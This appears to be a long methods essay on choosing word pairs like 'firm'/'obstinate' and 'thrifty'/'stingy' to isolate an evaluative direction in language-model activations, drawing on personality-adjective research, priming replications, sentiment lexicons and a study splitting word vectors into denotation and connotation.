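A valence direction computed from four-word sets will therefore come mainly from words about self-restraint and assertiveness. It may not work on "cruel" or "kind", which matter at least as much in judgments of people. Bentham's triads had a similar problem, since there were many for money but few for most other motives.

Saucier and colleagues used 435 common English adjectives and 430 German ones, without choosing words to suit the method. Saucier had helped to compile the English list for earlier research, and Ostendorf had compiled the German one separately. In the American sample, 320 students rated themselves, and 316 of them also rated somebody they knew and liked. The German data came from 393 self-ratings and 382 ratings by acquaintances. For each respondent, the researchers removed the part of the ratings that they could predict from each word's general desirability,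 then looked for dimensions in what was left.

The same two descriptive dimensions appeared in both languages, although the axes were rotated by about 45 degrees in German. The solution with two dimensions was also very stable. When the researchers split the German words into halves, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.96 on both dimensions. With four dimensions, the lowest correlation was 0.76. Di Blas, Forzi and Peabody (2000), in *Evaluative And Descriptive Dimensions From Italian Personality Factors*, had already found one evaluative and two descriptive dimensions in Italian.

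Saucier and colleagues arranged the words on a circle, with tight opposite loose and assertive opposite unassertive, and divided it into eight sections. The German words for "stingy" and "miserly" fell in the section directly opposite the words for "generous" and "extravagant", as Peabody's set requires. In the scales they built from the English words, "thrifty" is in the tight section and "firm" is halfway between tight and assertive. "Brave" is in the same section as "firm", but "reckless" is a quarter of the circle away, halfway between assertive and loose, which is another reason to avoid "brave" and "reckless" as a pair.

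Two words in the same section can still describe quite different traits. The tight section, for example, contains "thrifty", "perfectionistic" and "unaffectionate". A two-dimensional circle can therefore help identify a badly matched pair, but it isn't enough to confirm that a pair is well matched.

### The same design with vectors

Let T, S, G and X stand for a model's activations for "thrifty", "stingy", "generous" and "extravagant", all from the same layer and the same sentence. An experimenter can combine them in three ways:

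evaluation = ½[(T + G) − (S + X)]

description = ½[(T + S) − (G + X)]

interaction = T − S − G + X

The evaluation contrast is the words of praise minus the words of blame, and the description contrast is the words for holding on to money minus the words for parting with it. The *interaction*, a term from statistics, is (T − S) − (G − X), the difference between the two steps from blame to praise. It is zero if each activation is the sum of a description and an evaluation, the two words in each row have the same description, and the gap in evaluation is the same in both rows.

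The description contrast also works when there is no neutral word, which was the problem Bentham raised. The average of "thrifty" and "stingy" can replace a neutral name for holding on to money. Saucier and colleagues built their neutral scales this way, mixing desirable and undesirable words from each section of the circle until the average desirability was between 5.04 and 5.27 on a scale from 1 to 9.

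A small example shows what the contrasts do with a residue. Suppose a model uses three numbers, for saving, goodness and something extra that only "stingy" conveys, such as disregard for others:

T = (1, 1, 0)

S = (1, −1, 1)

G = (−1, 1, 0)

X = (−1, −1, 0)

The simple difference T − S is (0, 2, −1), which contains the intended 2 units of goodness and a residue of −1. For the evaluation contrast, T + G is (0, 2, 0) and S + X is (0, −2, 1), so half their difference is (0, 2, −0.5). Adding the second pair halves the residue because "generous" and "extravagant" don't differ in the extra number. The interaction is (0, 0, −1), which is the full residue from T − S.

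The four-word set here both reduces the residue and gives a warning that some is present. The warning matters more, because averaging T − S with the difference from any other clean pair would have reduced the residue just as much.

The opposite descriptions are useful when the words of blame are more extreme than the words of praise. Suppose stingy people save more than thrifty people do, and extravagant people spend more than generous people do, so that S = (1.5, −1, 0) and X = (−1.5, −1, 0), with T and G as before. Then T − S = (−0.5, 2, 0), which would push a person towards spending more, and G − X = (0.5, 2, 0), which would push a person towards spending less by the same amount. These effects cancel, so the evaluation contrast is (0, 2, 0). A second pair about saving too much would not have cancelled the −0.5 in T − S.

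In a real model the interaction will never be exactly zero, so an experimenter has to decide how small is small enough. One possible measure, which is a proposal and not a published method, is half the length of the interaction divided by the length of the evaluation contrast. If T − S and G − X are equally long and unrelated, this ratio is about 1, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost at right angles. If they are equally long and 60 degrees apart, it is about 0.58, and if they are identical, it is 0. In the example with the extra number for "stingy", it is 0.24.

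A single set is not enough to interpret that ratio, because any oddity of any of the four words affects the interaction. For instance, "extravagant" is a long word that also describes hats and claims, and its activation may reflect that. An experimenter needs many sets to find out whether the interactions have something in common or only reflect such oddities.

### Residues that leave the interaction at zero

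Now suppose that "extravagant" has the extra number too, so X = (−1, −1, 1), while the other three words keep their values from the first example. The results change as follows:

| Quantity | Extra only in "stingy" | Extra in both words of blame |
|---|---|---|
| T − S | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Evaluation | (0, 2, −0.5) | (0, 2, −1) |
| Description | (2, 0, 0.5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Interaction | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |

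The evaluation contrast now contains all of the residue, so it is no better than the simple pair. The interaction does not reveal the problem, and the description contrast looks clean. Because the extra number is present in both negative words and absent from both positive ones, no arithmetic on the four vectors can separate it from evaluation.

Excess is the obvious candidate for this shared element. If "stingy" means keeping more than is right and "extravagant" means spending more than is right, then both words of blame include the idea of excess. The saving and the spending cancel, as in the example with 1.5, but the excess remains. Using more sets of this type will not help, because "timid" and "rash" also mean going too far, in opposite directions.

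How much this matters depends on whether saying that someone goes too far describes them or only expresses disapproval. If it only expresses disapproval, it belongs in the evaluation contrast. But the contrast might also include moderation, which would make a steered model describe people as balanced and sensible when the experimenter only wanted it to describe them kindly. Words of blame that don't imply excess could help to test this. For example, a dishonest person hasn't gone too far with something that would be fine in smaller amounts. An experimenter could check whether the contrast also points from "dishonest" to "honest", although this too is only a proposal.

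There is a further way for a residue to go undetected, and it affects the money words directly. Since "thrifty" is mostly about one's own spending and "stingy" about giving to others, the natural opposite of "thrifty" is "extravagant", and the natural opposite of "stingy" is "generous". The set may therefore consist of two different scales, instead of two evaluations of one scale. With axes for restraint in one's own spending, giving to others, and goodness, the words would be:

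T = (1, 0, 1)

X = (−1, 0, −1)

G = (0, 1, 1)

S = (0, −1, −1)

The evaluation contrast is (1, 1, 2), so it would make a person more careful with their own money and more giving, as well as better. The interaction is zero again. It equals (T + X) − (S + G), and each bracket adds a pair of exact opposites, which cancel. Two such pairs always give zero, whatever the words describe.

Spending little on oneself and giving a lot to others may be what being good with money consists of, as a defender of the set might argue. But that doesn't help convert "obstinate" into "firm", because those habits aren't what makes someone good at arguments.

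A large interaction is therefore good evidence that a set is flawed, but a small one is only weak evidence that the set is sound. The four words are still useful for scoring a steering experiment, because a change from "stingy" to "generous" instead of "thrifty" means that steering has changed the description as well as the evaluation.

### A set for "firm" and "obstinate"

To extend Russell's pair, one needs a word of praise and a word of blame for people who give way. "Flexible" and "spineless" are natural choices:

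| Description | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom gives way | firm | obstinate |
| Often gives way | flexible | spineless |

This set looks good at first sight. If a manager moves a deadline after hearing from the staff, one colleague could call the manager flexible and another could say spineless. If the manager keeps the deadline, they could say firm or obstinate.

But it has the same weakness as the money words. "Firm" and "spineless" describe whether somebody stands up to pressure, while "flexible" and "obstinate" describe whether somebody responds to reasons. A judge who ignores a threatening crowd but changes her mind after reading new evidence is both firm and flexible, which would hardly be possible if the words described opposite amounts of the same thing. The evaluation contrast from this set would probably make people both braver and more reasonable, and the interaction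 would not reveal it.

The words also differ in strength. "Spineless" is an insult, whereas "obstinate" could appear in a polite reference. If "firm" and "flexible" both score 1 for goodness, "obstinate" scores −1, and "spineless" scores −2, then the interaction along the goodness axis is 1 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −1, even if the descriptions match perfectly. So a nonzero interaction doesn't prove that there is descriptive residue, because the two evaluative steps may differ in size.

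Replacing "obstinate" with "pig-headed" would match the two words of blame more closely, since both would be rude and both would compare a person to an animal or a body part. But it would also hide the rudeness. With "obstinate", half of the rudeness of "spineless" enters the evaluation contrast and the interaction reveals it, whereas with "pig-headed" all of it enters the evaluation contrast and the interaction is zero. It is safer to keep "obstinate" despite the mismatch and look for milder words for giving way, such as "accommodating" and "weak".

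"Flexible" is also a poor choice because it often describes working hours, tickets and hoses. Putting it in a sentence about a person reduces the problem, as it does for "firm". "Accommodating" has fewer other uses, but it suggests kindness, which "firm" does not.

### Checking the sets against personality ratings

Peabody and Goldberg's results allow a rough check of three sets against human ratings. The study used 57 scales, each running between two opposite words, on seven datasets. Five datasets came from students' ratings of themselves and of people they liked or disliked, and two came from judgments of how similar the words were in meaning. For 40 of the scales, Peabody and Goldberg estimated loadings, which are roughly each scale's correlations with evaluation, tightness and assertiveness.

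The scale from "extravagant" (X) to "thrifty" (T) has loadings of 0.18 on evaluation, 0.53 on tightness and −0.15 on assertiveness. The corresponding loadings for the scale from "stingy" (S) to "generous" (G) are 0.39, −0.46 and −0.20. The evaluation contrast is the average of the two scales, ½[(T − X) + (G − S)]. The same method works with "cautious", "timid", "bold" and "rash".

"Firm" and "obstinate" are not among the scales, but there is one from "nonpersistent" to "persistent" and another from "inflexible" to "flexible". "Persistent" and "inflexible" can stand in for Russell's pair, although "nonpersistent" is much weaker than "spineless". The calculated contrasts are:

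| Words of praise minus words of blame | Evaluation | Tightness | Assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| thrifty, generous − stingy, extravagant | 0.29 | 0.04 | −0.18 |
| cautious, bold − timid, rash | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| persistent, flexible − inflexible, nonpersistent | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Average of the three | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

None of the sets isolates evaluation completely. In the money set, the difference in tightness almost disappears, as it should, but the words of praise are noticeably less assertive than the words of blame. A vector made from this set could therefore make people sound meeker as well as better. Peabody's other set is worse, since its remaining differences in tightness and assertiveness are together slightly larger than its difference in evaluation. This is because "cautious" and "rash" differ mainly in tightness while "bold" and "timid" differ mainly in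 assertiveness, so they too are two separate scales. The stand-ins for "firm" and "obstinate" do best, which is surprising given the problems with that set.

The average isolates evaluation much better than any single set does, because the residues point in different directions and nearly cancel. With only three sets, some of this must be luck. The ratings also partly reflect which traits occur together in real people, not just what the words mean, and a model's activations may have a different structure. Tightness and assertiveness are only two of the many things that could differ. Neither directly measures whether somebody spends too much on himself or gives too little to others, so a residue of that kind could survive the averaging without appearing in the table. Each scale gives only the difference between its two ends, so the interaction can't be calculated unless people rate each of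 the four words separately.

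## Testing pairs on human readers

To test whether two words fit the same conduct, researchers can describe the conduct without naming it and see which word readers choose. This gives more direct evidence than ratings on personality scales. Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977), in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, used this test at Princeton University to prepare an experiment on how words influence people's impressions of others.

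### One passage, two words

The researchers began with 20 pairs of adjectives. In their judgment, the words in each pair referred to very similar behaviour but differed in desirability, like "neat" and "obsessive" or "assertive" and "aggressive". They wrote a short passage for each pair, meant to fit both words, and asked 30 pilot readers to describe the person in it with a single word. These four passages divided the readers most evenly:

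| Pair | Readers on the approving side | Readers on the disapproving side |
|---|---|---|
| adventurous / reckless | 43% | 43% |
| self-confident / conceited | 50% | 40% |
| independent / aloof | 43% | 43% |
| persistent / stubborn | 53% | 43% |

In the last row, 16 readers chose one word of the pair, 13 chose the other, and one chose a different word. The split is roughly even, but with only 30 readers, the true share for "persistent" could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters.

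Still, people with no stake in the matter read the same text and chose words with opposite evaluations. Bentham's heir and shopkeeper also disagreed about one man, but they had a financial interest in the matter.

The wording of the passages makes this less impressive. Donald, the man they describe, finishes whatever he decides to do, however long or difficult it is, and rarely changes his mind, "even when it might well have been better if he had". That last clause describes what "obstinate" seems to add to "firm", which is persisting despite good reasons to give way. Readers who chose "stubborn" may have been thinking of this clause, and readers who chose "persistent" may have been thinking of how he finishes things. If so, they were naming different parts of Donald's conduct, not evaluating the same part differently. The passage for "adventurous" and "reckless" has a similar flaw, because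 Donald pilots a jet-powered boat "without knowing very much about boats".

"Self-confident" and "conceited" are a better pair in this respect. The passage says Donald is "well aware of his ability to do many things well", so his high opinion of himself is correct. But 40% of the readers chose a word on the "conceited" side, so they can't have taken the word to mean that he overrated himself. They may have thought he was showing off, since the passage adds that one could guess his opinion from the way he acted.

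An experimenter could easily test how much the extra clause matters by removing it from the "stubborn" passage for half the readers. If hardly any of those readers then chose "stubborn", the word would depend on more than Donald's persistence.

The 16 discarded pairs aren't necessarily bad, because a lopsided result may only mean that the passage was badly written. Higgins and colleagues needed four ambiguous passages and weren't trying to judge all 20 pairs.

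### Hearing the words before the story

In the main experiment, 60 students took part in what they believed were two unrelated studies. In the first, they named the background colours of ten slides. Before each slide they heard a word, which they had to remember for eight to ten seconds and then repeat. Six of the ten words were nouns such as "furniture", and the other four described traits. Psychologists use this technique, called *priming*, to see whether exposing people to a word affects a later judgment.

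There were four sets of trait words. The numbers are average likability ratings on a scale from 0 to 600, from norms Anderson published in 1968.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Fits Donald | adventurous, self-confident, independent, persistent (416) | reckless, conceited, aloof, stubborn (149) |
| Doesn't fit Donald | obedient, neat, satirical, grateful (418) | disrespectful, listless, clumsy, sly (152) |

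The students then read the four passages as one paragraph about Donald, supposedly to test their reading comprehension. Forty of them, ten for each set of words, had to name his traits. Higgins and colleagues counted how many students used mostly positive or mostly negative terms:

| Words heard beforehand | Mostly positive | Mostly negative | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, fitting | 7 | 1 | 2 |
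| Negative, fitting | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Positive, not fitting | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Negative, not fitting | 5 | 3 | 2 |

About 55% of the students' terms were new words similar in meaning to the ones they had heard, such as "daring" or "loner". The pattern was the same when the researchers left out the repeated words.

All 60 students also rated how desirable Donald was, on a scale from −5 to +5. Among the 40 who had heard fitting words, the average rating was 0.8 after positive words and 0.3 after negative words, a gap too small to rule out chance. Ten to fourteen days later the averages were 1.0 and −0.8, and the gap was barely statistically significant. Higgins and colleagues suggest that the students at first noticed that their impression was biased and corrected for it.

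The words that didn't fit Donald matter most for steering. "Grateful" and "neat" are as likable as "adventurous" and "persistent", and the students who heard them also read about Donald's conduct. If hearing likable words could make readers approve of any conduct they read about, these students should have preferred "persistent" to "stubborn". They didn't, and the results leaned slightly the other way. Leaving out the students with equal numbers, 14 of 16 followed the evaluation of the words they had heard when the words fitted Donald, but only 5 of 15 did when the words didn't fit.

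Adding a general valence direction to a model's activation for "obstinate" is similarly risky, because the activation already contains the description but the approval comes from unrelated words. If a model behaved like these students, that approval would have little effect, while the difference between "firm" and "obstinate" might work well because it also carries some description.

However, the unsuitable words also have descriptive meanings. Higgins and colleagues point out that "listless" conflicts with both "adventurous" and "reckless", which could explain the slight reversal. So the experiment tested approval attached to a description that didn't fit, rather than approval alone. A valence direction that contained only valence would not have this problem.

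People who are keen enough to judge someone may also use a loose positive or negative impression. *Moderation of priming by goals* (Croizet and Fiske, 2000) proposed this for words that don't apply to the person being judged. According to its full title, feeling entitled to judge makes such impressions seem more usable.

### How trait priming has held up

Each of the groups that named Donald's traits had only ten students. When seven of ten people do something, the true rate could be as low as 35% or as high as 93%. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of this experiment, but researchers have run large replications of a closely related one.

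For a long time, the evidence suggested that trait words could shift people's impressions of someone towards the words' meaning. *A Meta-Analysis of Priming Effects on Impression Formation* (Decoster and Claypool, 2004) pooled earlier experiments and found this effect. Its strength depended partly on whether the words applied to the person being judged. The average effect was 0.35 standard deviations, from 45 results and 4,794 participants, according to the blog post *hostile priming effects seem to be robust* (2016).

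Srull and Wyer ran the best-known experiment of this type in 1979. Participants put scrambled sentences in order, then read about another Donald, whose behaviour was ambiguously hostile. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) covered 26 replications with 7,373 participants in total and found a difference of 0.08 points.

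The replications took place in lecture halls, which critics thought might have been too distracting. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues tried again in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (2021), with 29 research groups, nearly all in quiet laboratories. Each group also wrote and pretested its own sentences and story, in case the old ones no longer suited its participants. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations with the original materials and 0.06 with the new ones, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The same data clearly showed that men are taller than women, so careless participants or badly recorded answers probably don't explain the failure to detect a priming effect.

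McCarthy and colleagues have serious doubts about methods like Srull and Wyer's, but they are less confident about extending this to other traits and other ways of presenting the words. Holding "persistent" in memory for ten seconds is a different task from unscrambling sentences about violence.

Results for priming in general are no more encouraging. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 close replications of experiments in which subtle cues were supposed to change people's thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. Of the 18 replications that included an original author, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. The average effect in the independent replications was 0.002 standard deviations.

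Defenders of priming cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues, which found an average effect of 0.37 on behaviour. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that only three of the meta-analysis's 224 reports were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans in advance, and that the preregistered studies had an average effect of about 0.02. Three reports can't settle much, but the independent replications also suggest little or no effect.

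The priming result of Higgins and colleagues therefore deserves little weight. This includes the finding that the unsuitable words influenced nobody, which is not evidence about valence if the method doesn't work. The pilot test is the part an experimenter should copy. This problem doesn't affect it, because its readers only had to name what they had just read about.

### Finding candidates

Writing and testing passages takes work, so it helps to screen the candidates first. Users of one internet forum have compiled a long list of conjugations, and its founder hoped it might eventually be useful for prompting or training language models. Readers can vote on whether each entry is a solid contribution. Some entries look promising, such as "curious", "inquisitive" and "nosy". Others can be rejected without testing. "Innocent", "accused" and "guilty" describe different legal situations, and "confident",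 "hesitant" and "doubtful", which ChatGPT suggested, don't describe similar behaviour.

The votes are of limited use because readers can vote for an entry for any reason, including that it is funny. A joke can also be funnier when the words describe different things, as with the innocent and the guilty. Readers also sometimes disagree about which word is more positive. ChatGPT offered "persuasive" as the positive word and "convincing" as the neutral one, but a commenter thought "convincing" was more positive.

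Published ratings are a better source for evaluation. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) contains scores for 55,001 English terms, including 10,073 phrases. The phrases are useful because Bentham could find no single word for many of his entries. Raters chose the feelings each term "is often associated with", on a scale from 3 (very positive) to −3 (very negative). Mohammad averaged the answers of about eight raters per term and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. The valence scores from two random halves of the raters had an average correlation of 0.99 over repeated splits.

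New raters would therefore give nearly the same scores, but the scores may not measure evaluation alone. Mohammad's instructions define positive feelings very broadly, including happiness and health as well as goodness. He notes that "banquet" is more positive than "funeral", but "funeral" gets a low score because funerals are sad, not because the word expresses blame. A gap between "thrifty" and "stingy" could likewise come partly from how unpleasant it is to deal with people who never share anything. The raters also saw each term by itself and were told to consider its main sense, which for "firm" may not have been a character trait.

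The same lexicon has scores for arousal (how active or calm something is) and dominance (how powerful or in control), which can reveal unwanted differences between two words. Ideally, the words in a pair would differ a lot in valence and little in the other two. Mohammad's *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* adds ratings of trust and sociability for about 26,000 words, which might capture the disregard for others in "stingy". These ratings would need careful interpretation, because warmth towards people is itself a large part of valence.

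Anderson's likability norms suit the experiment better for words that apply to people. They cover 555 personality traits, and liking a person is closer to approval than finding a word pleasant. Neither source measures whether two words have the same descriptive meaning.

A thesaurus may not solve that problem, because many of the synonyms it lists have the same sentiment. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, labelled nouns and adjectives for six kinds of connotation: social value, politeness, impact, factuality (whether the thing is tangible), sentiment and associated emotions. In 74.3% of the 2,216 synonym pairs they examined, the two words differed in at least one of these. "Persistent" and "relentless", for instance, had opposite social value. But 67.5% of the pairs had the same sentiment.

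So about 720 pairs differed in sentiment. Most of these probably paired a neutral word with a positive or negative one, because an average of 79% of differences were of that type across nearly all the kinds of connotation. If sentiment followed the average, only about 150 of the 2,216 pairs would contrast a positive word with a negative one, and many of those would also differ in other connotations.

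Even that estimate is shaky, because Allaway and McKeown derived their labels automatically from older word lists. They compared four of the six kinds of label, not including sentiment, with the judgments of nine researchers, and the labels matched 64.2% of the time on average. In one of their examples, "dizzy" is positive and "giddy" is neutral, which few readers would accept. People therefore still have to check the pairs a thesaurus suggests.

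### A rating protocol

The proposed protocol below uses the open question from Higgins and colleagues' pilot test and a version of Mohammad's rating scale. It asks some readers about description and others about evaluation, because a reader who has just said that a speaker dislikes Ann may then assume the worst about everything she does. For the same reason, each reader should see only one word from any pair.

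1. *Naming.* Write a short passage about Ann that reports her conduct and leaves out whether it was wise. Ask 100 readers for one word that describes her. Keep the pair for now if at least 30 readers choose each word or a close synonym.
2. *Description.* Give new readers only the sentence "A colleague says that Ann is obstinate", or the same sentence with "firm". Ask them to estimate what Ann does, in numbers.
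3. *Evaluation.* Give the same sentences to a third group. Ask, "How does the colleague feel about this trait of Ann's?", with answers from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive).
4. *Truth and tone.* Give a fourth group the passage with the missing facts filled in, followed by one of the words. Ask first whether the word is true of Ann, and then whether it is a kind way to describe her.

The second step needs different questions for each pair. At least one should cover the description that the words are supposed to share, and at least one should look for a suspected residue:

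| Pair | Shared description | Suspected residue |
|---|---|---|
| firm / obstinate | Ten people ask Ann to change her mind. How many succeed? | Of those she refuses, how many have their facts right? |
| thrifty / stingy | Ann has £100 to spare this month. How much of it does she save? | How much of it does she spend on other people? |

Suppose readers estimate that two people in ten would succeed in changing Ann's mind, whether they saw "firm" or "obstinate". The pair has then passed on the shared description. But if readers also estimate that two of the other eight have their facts right when Ann is "firm", and five when she is "obstinate", the words still differ in what they describe. Asking for numbers helps keep evaluation out of the answers, whereas "How unreasonable is Ann?" would ask for an evaluation directly.

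Some prejudice against an "obstinate" person will probably still affect the numbers, so the fourth step is needed. Its passage should have two versions, one in which the people who ask Ann to change her mind have their facts wrong and one in which they have them right. If "obstinate" differs from "firm" only in evaluation, readers should accept both words as true in both versions, and object to "obstinate" only as unkind. If they call "obstinate" false when Ann was right and true when she was wrong, the word describes more than how seldom she gives way.

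Readers may be reluctant to call a harsh word true even if they accept every fact behind it. A control pair such as "dog" and "cur" would show how strong this reluctance is. Readers should judge that those two words describe the same thing, and that "firm" and "flexible" don't. If the test can't separate these two pairs, its result for "firm" and "obstinate" can't be relied on. Mohammad's check for careless raters is also worth copying. About 2% of his questions had known answers, and he discarded all the ratings of anyone who got more than a fifth of those questions wrong.

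The number of readers matters most in the second step, where the experimenter hopes to find no difference, because a small study will often miss a real one. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would be harmless and then test whether the real one is smaller, as McCarthy and colleagues did in 2021 with a limit of 0.35 standard deviations. If the two words truly don't differ, that limit requires about 140 readers per word for an 80% chance of passing the test on a single question. A limit of 0.2 requires about 430. One reader can judge words from many pairs, so a long list of candidates needn't require many more people.

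Readers rate every word separately, so the same data would also give the interaction for four-word sets like Peabody's. Pairs that fail can still be useful. If readers agree that "stingy" implies spending less on other people, an experimenter knows to check for that difference when a model steered with that pair starts describing somebody as generous.

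## An attempt to split word vectors into denotation and connotation

Human readers can show whether people take two words to describe the same thing. The subtraction argument also needs a word's vector to divide into a description and an evaluation. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) attempted a similar division with political phrases in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* They wanted to separate a phrase's *denotation*, the thing it refers to, from its *connotation*, which they measured by which party uses it.

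### Word vectors and their labels

The word vectors in this study have 300 numbers each. A program called Word2Vec learns them by predicting which words appear near each other, so words that appear near similar words get similar vectors. Political scientists still use it; *Frankly Speaking* (2026), for example, applies it to the phrase "election integrity" in messages from members of Congress. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so "firm" has one vector for a firm handshake, a law firm and a firm headteacher.

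Democrats and Republicans surround the same policy with different words, so the word vectors mix policy with party. When Webson and colleagues plotted the words nearest to "government-run healthcare" and "economic stimulus", they clustered by party as strongly as by policy.

To separate denotation from connotation, the researchers needed sentences labeled for both. They took speeches in Congress from 1981 to 2011 and used the speaker's party as the connotation label. For denotation labels, they searched the speeches for the titles of bills. If a speech mentioned a bill, they assumed that speech and the next three were about that bill. This gave them about 382,000 sentences on 1,029 bills, which they also sorted into 41 policy topics. They also used 3.2 million sentences from news articles, with the publisher's political leaning as the connotation label and no denotation labels.

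### Splitting each vector in two

The method trains several small networks together:

1. One map gives each word a denotation vector, and another gives it a connotation vector. Each has 300 numbers, like the original.
2. Two classifiers receive the average of the denotation vectors in a sentence. One guesses which bill the sentence is about, and the other guesses the speaker's party.
3. Training adjusts the denotation map until the first classifier guesses well and the second can do no better than 50:50. The party classifier keeps learning throughout, so the map has to remove whatever that classifier finds. This kind of contest is called adversarial training.
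4. The connotation map goes through the same process with the roles reversed, so that its vectors reveal the party and hide the bill.
5. A final network tries to rebuild each word's original vector from its two new ones.

Training minimises a total called the loss:

denotation loss = *s*(error in guessing the bill) + *s*(distance of the party guess from 50:50)

connotation loss = *s*(error in guessing the party) + *s*(distance of the bill guess from an even spread)

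reconstruction loss = 1 − cos(rebuilt vector, original vector)

total loss = denotation loss + connotation loss + reconstruction loss

Here *s* is the sigmoid function, which keeps each term between 0 and 1. The cosine, cos, is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

When Webson and colleagues removed the reconstruction loss as a check, the maps kept a few clues that identified the bill or the party and discarded the rest of the word's meaning.

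The classifiers also had to be fairly powerful. When the researchers trained the maps against one-layer classifiers, a four-layer classifier could then recover the supposedly removed information as well as it could from the original, unsplit vectors. A weak classifier's failure to find evaluation in a vector is thus poor evidence that the evaluation has been removed, so the researchers used four layers throughout.

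For sentences without denotation labels, the researchers replaced the bill classifier with Word2Vec's own task of predicting nearby words. Anything political party doesn't explain then counts as denotation, including how formal or rude a word is.

The network that rebuilds the original vector adds a contribution from the denotation vector to one from the connotation vector. This resembles Bentham's account of a word's meaning as a sum, but it doesn't test that account. Training can adjust 600 numbers for each word to reproduce 300, so a good reconstruction is possible even if the original vector has no such structure.

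### The Luntz pairs

The split worked by the researchers' main measure. They took words that one party said more than 70% of the time and looked at each word's ten nearest neighbours. In the original vectors, 35% of the neighbours shared the word's policy topic and 76% shared its party. In the denotation vectors trained on topic labels, the figures were 53% and 59%. In the connotation vectors, they were 7% and 98%.

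A harder test used pairs of phrases that supposedly have the same denotation but opposite connotations. Most came from *The New American Lexicon*, a leaked report by the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who used focus groups to find wording that helped the party.

If the split works, the two phrases should become more similar in denotation and less similar in connotation. The table gives the change in cosine for some pairs, with denotation first. A dash means the vocabulary lacked at least one of the phrases.

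| Pair | Congress, bill labels | Congress, topic labels | Congress, no denotation labels | News, no denotation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| estate tax / death tax | +0.05, −0.76 | +0.08, −0.84 | 0.00, −0.98 | +0.01, −0.06 |
| undocumented workers / illegal aliens | +0.03, −0.01 | −0.09, +0.14 | +0.03, −1.28 | +0.01, −0.20 |
| capitalism / free market | +0.11, +0.03 | +0.14, +0.16 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.01, −0.02 |
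| star wars / strategic defense initiative | – | – | −0.16, −0.69 | – |
| waterboarding / interrogation | – | – | −0.04, −0.22 | +0.01, −0.01 |
| All pairs that moved correctly | 4 of 5, 3 of 5 | 4 of 5, 3 of 5 | 5 of 13, 13 of 13 | 10 of 11, 10 of 11 |

With bill labels, the similarity of "estate tax" and "death tax" rose from 0.89 to 0.94 in denotation and fell to 0.13 in connotation, as intended. But with topic labels, the similarity of the pair in the paper's title fell in denotation and rose in connotation. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since only 2,160 of the labelled sentences were about immigration, compared with 28,392 about taxation.

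The score of 10 out of 11 for the news articles is less impressive than it looks. The pairs started with similarities between 0.89 and 0.99, which left little room for improvement, and the largest gain in denotation was 0.05. In three of the ten successes, the gain rounds to zero.

"Star wars" was a nickname for the strategic defense initiative, President Reagan's plan for shooting down missiles. The two phrases name the same thing, but they moved apart in denotation by 0.16, one of the largest errors in the table. "Trickle-down" and "cut taxes" moved slightly closer in the same model, although a tax cut for the poor isn't trickle-down economics. At least without denotation labels, a pair's movement is not a reliable sign of whether its two phrases have the same denotation.

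### A search engine with the split vectors

Webson and colleagues also put the vectors from the news articles into a search engine. They collected 410 politically slanted queries on subjects such as healthcare and guns, and compared the results from the original vectors with those from the denotation vectors. For right-leaning queries, 57% of the top 100 articles came from right-leaning outlets when the search used the original vectors, while the denotation vectors gave an almost even balance of left and right.

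The results also became much less relevant. The researchers judged the top ten results for a sample of ten queries, without knowing which vectors had produced them. They found 78% of the results from the original vectors relevant, but only 37% of those from the denotation vectors. Some of the new balance may therefore come from articles that had little to do with the query.

The connotation vectors scored 64%, higher than the denotation vectors. The denotation vectors should have been better at finding articles on the right subject if they had kept what the phrases refer to and lost only their slant. The split seems to have removed a lot of description along with the slant, though the test used only ten queries and Webson and colleagues expect that denotation labels would help.

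### Party use and approval

Connotation in this study means which party uses a phrase, so even a perfect split would not have isolated approval or disapproval. Republicans use the hostile name "death tax", while Democrats use "voodoo economics" as a hostile name for supply-side economics. Subtracting the Democratic phrase from the Republican one therefore moves towards disapproval in the tax pair and towards approval in the economics pair. Averaging over many such pairs would keep the difference in party and mostly cancel the difference in approval.

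A party's use of a word can also reflect things unrelated to attitude. *Detecting Political Biases of Named Entities and Hashtags on Twitter* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) scored words for party leaning based on politicians' tweets. Hashtags for electoral districts, such as #va10 for one in Virginia, were among the most conservative, though they express no approval or disapproval.

Webson and colleagues accept that connotation is much broader than party. They also note that "the cafe is great" and "the cafe is terrible" are true in different circumstances, and criticise research that treats this difference as only style. By that standard, some of the difference between "thrifty" and "stingy" might belong to denotation. The connotations that Allaway and McKeown labelled in the same year, such as social value, are closer to evaluation than party is. Vectors trained on those labels captured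 more connotation than ordinary word vectors did.

### The same policy and the same trait

Checking that two phrases name the same policy is easier than checking that two words describe the same trait. Anyone can look up which law people mean by "estate tax" and "death tax", but there is no law or register where they can look up who is obstinate.

Political pairs still need checking one by one, because the two terms may differ in denotation. Waterboarding is only one method of interrogation. Some speakers may call a three-year-old without papers an "illegal alien", but the child is not an undocumented worker. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of research on slanted news, lists "immigrants" and "aliens" as words with identical denotations, although under American law a tourist is an alien and not an immigrant.

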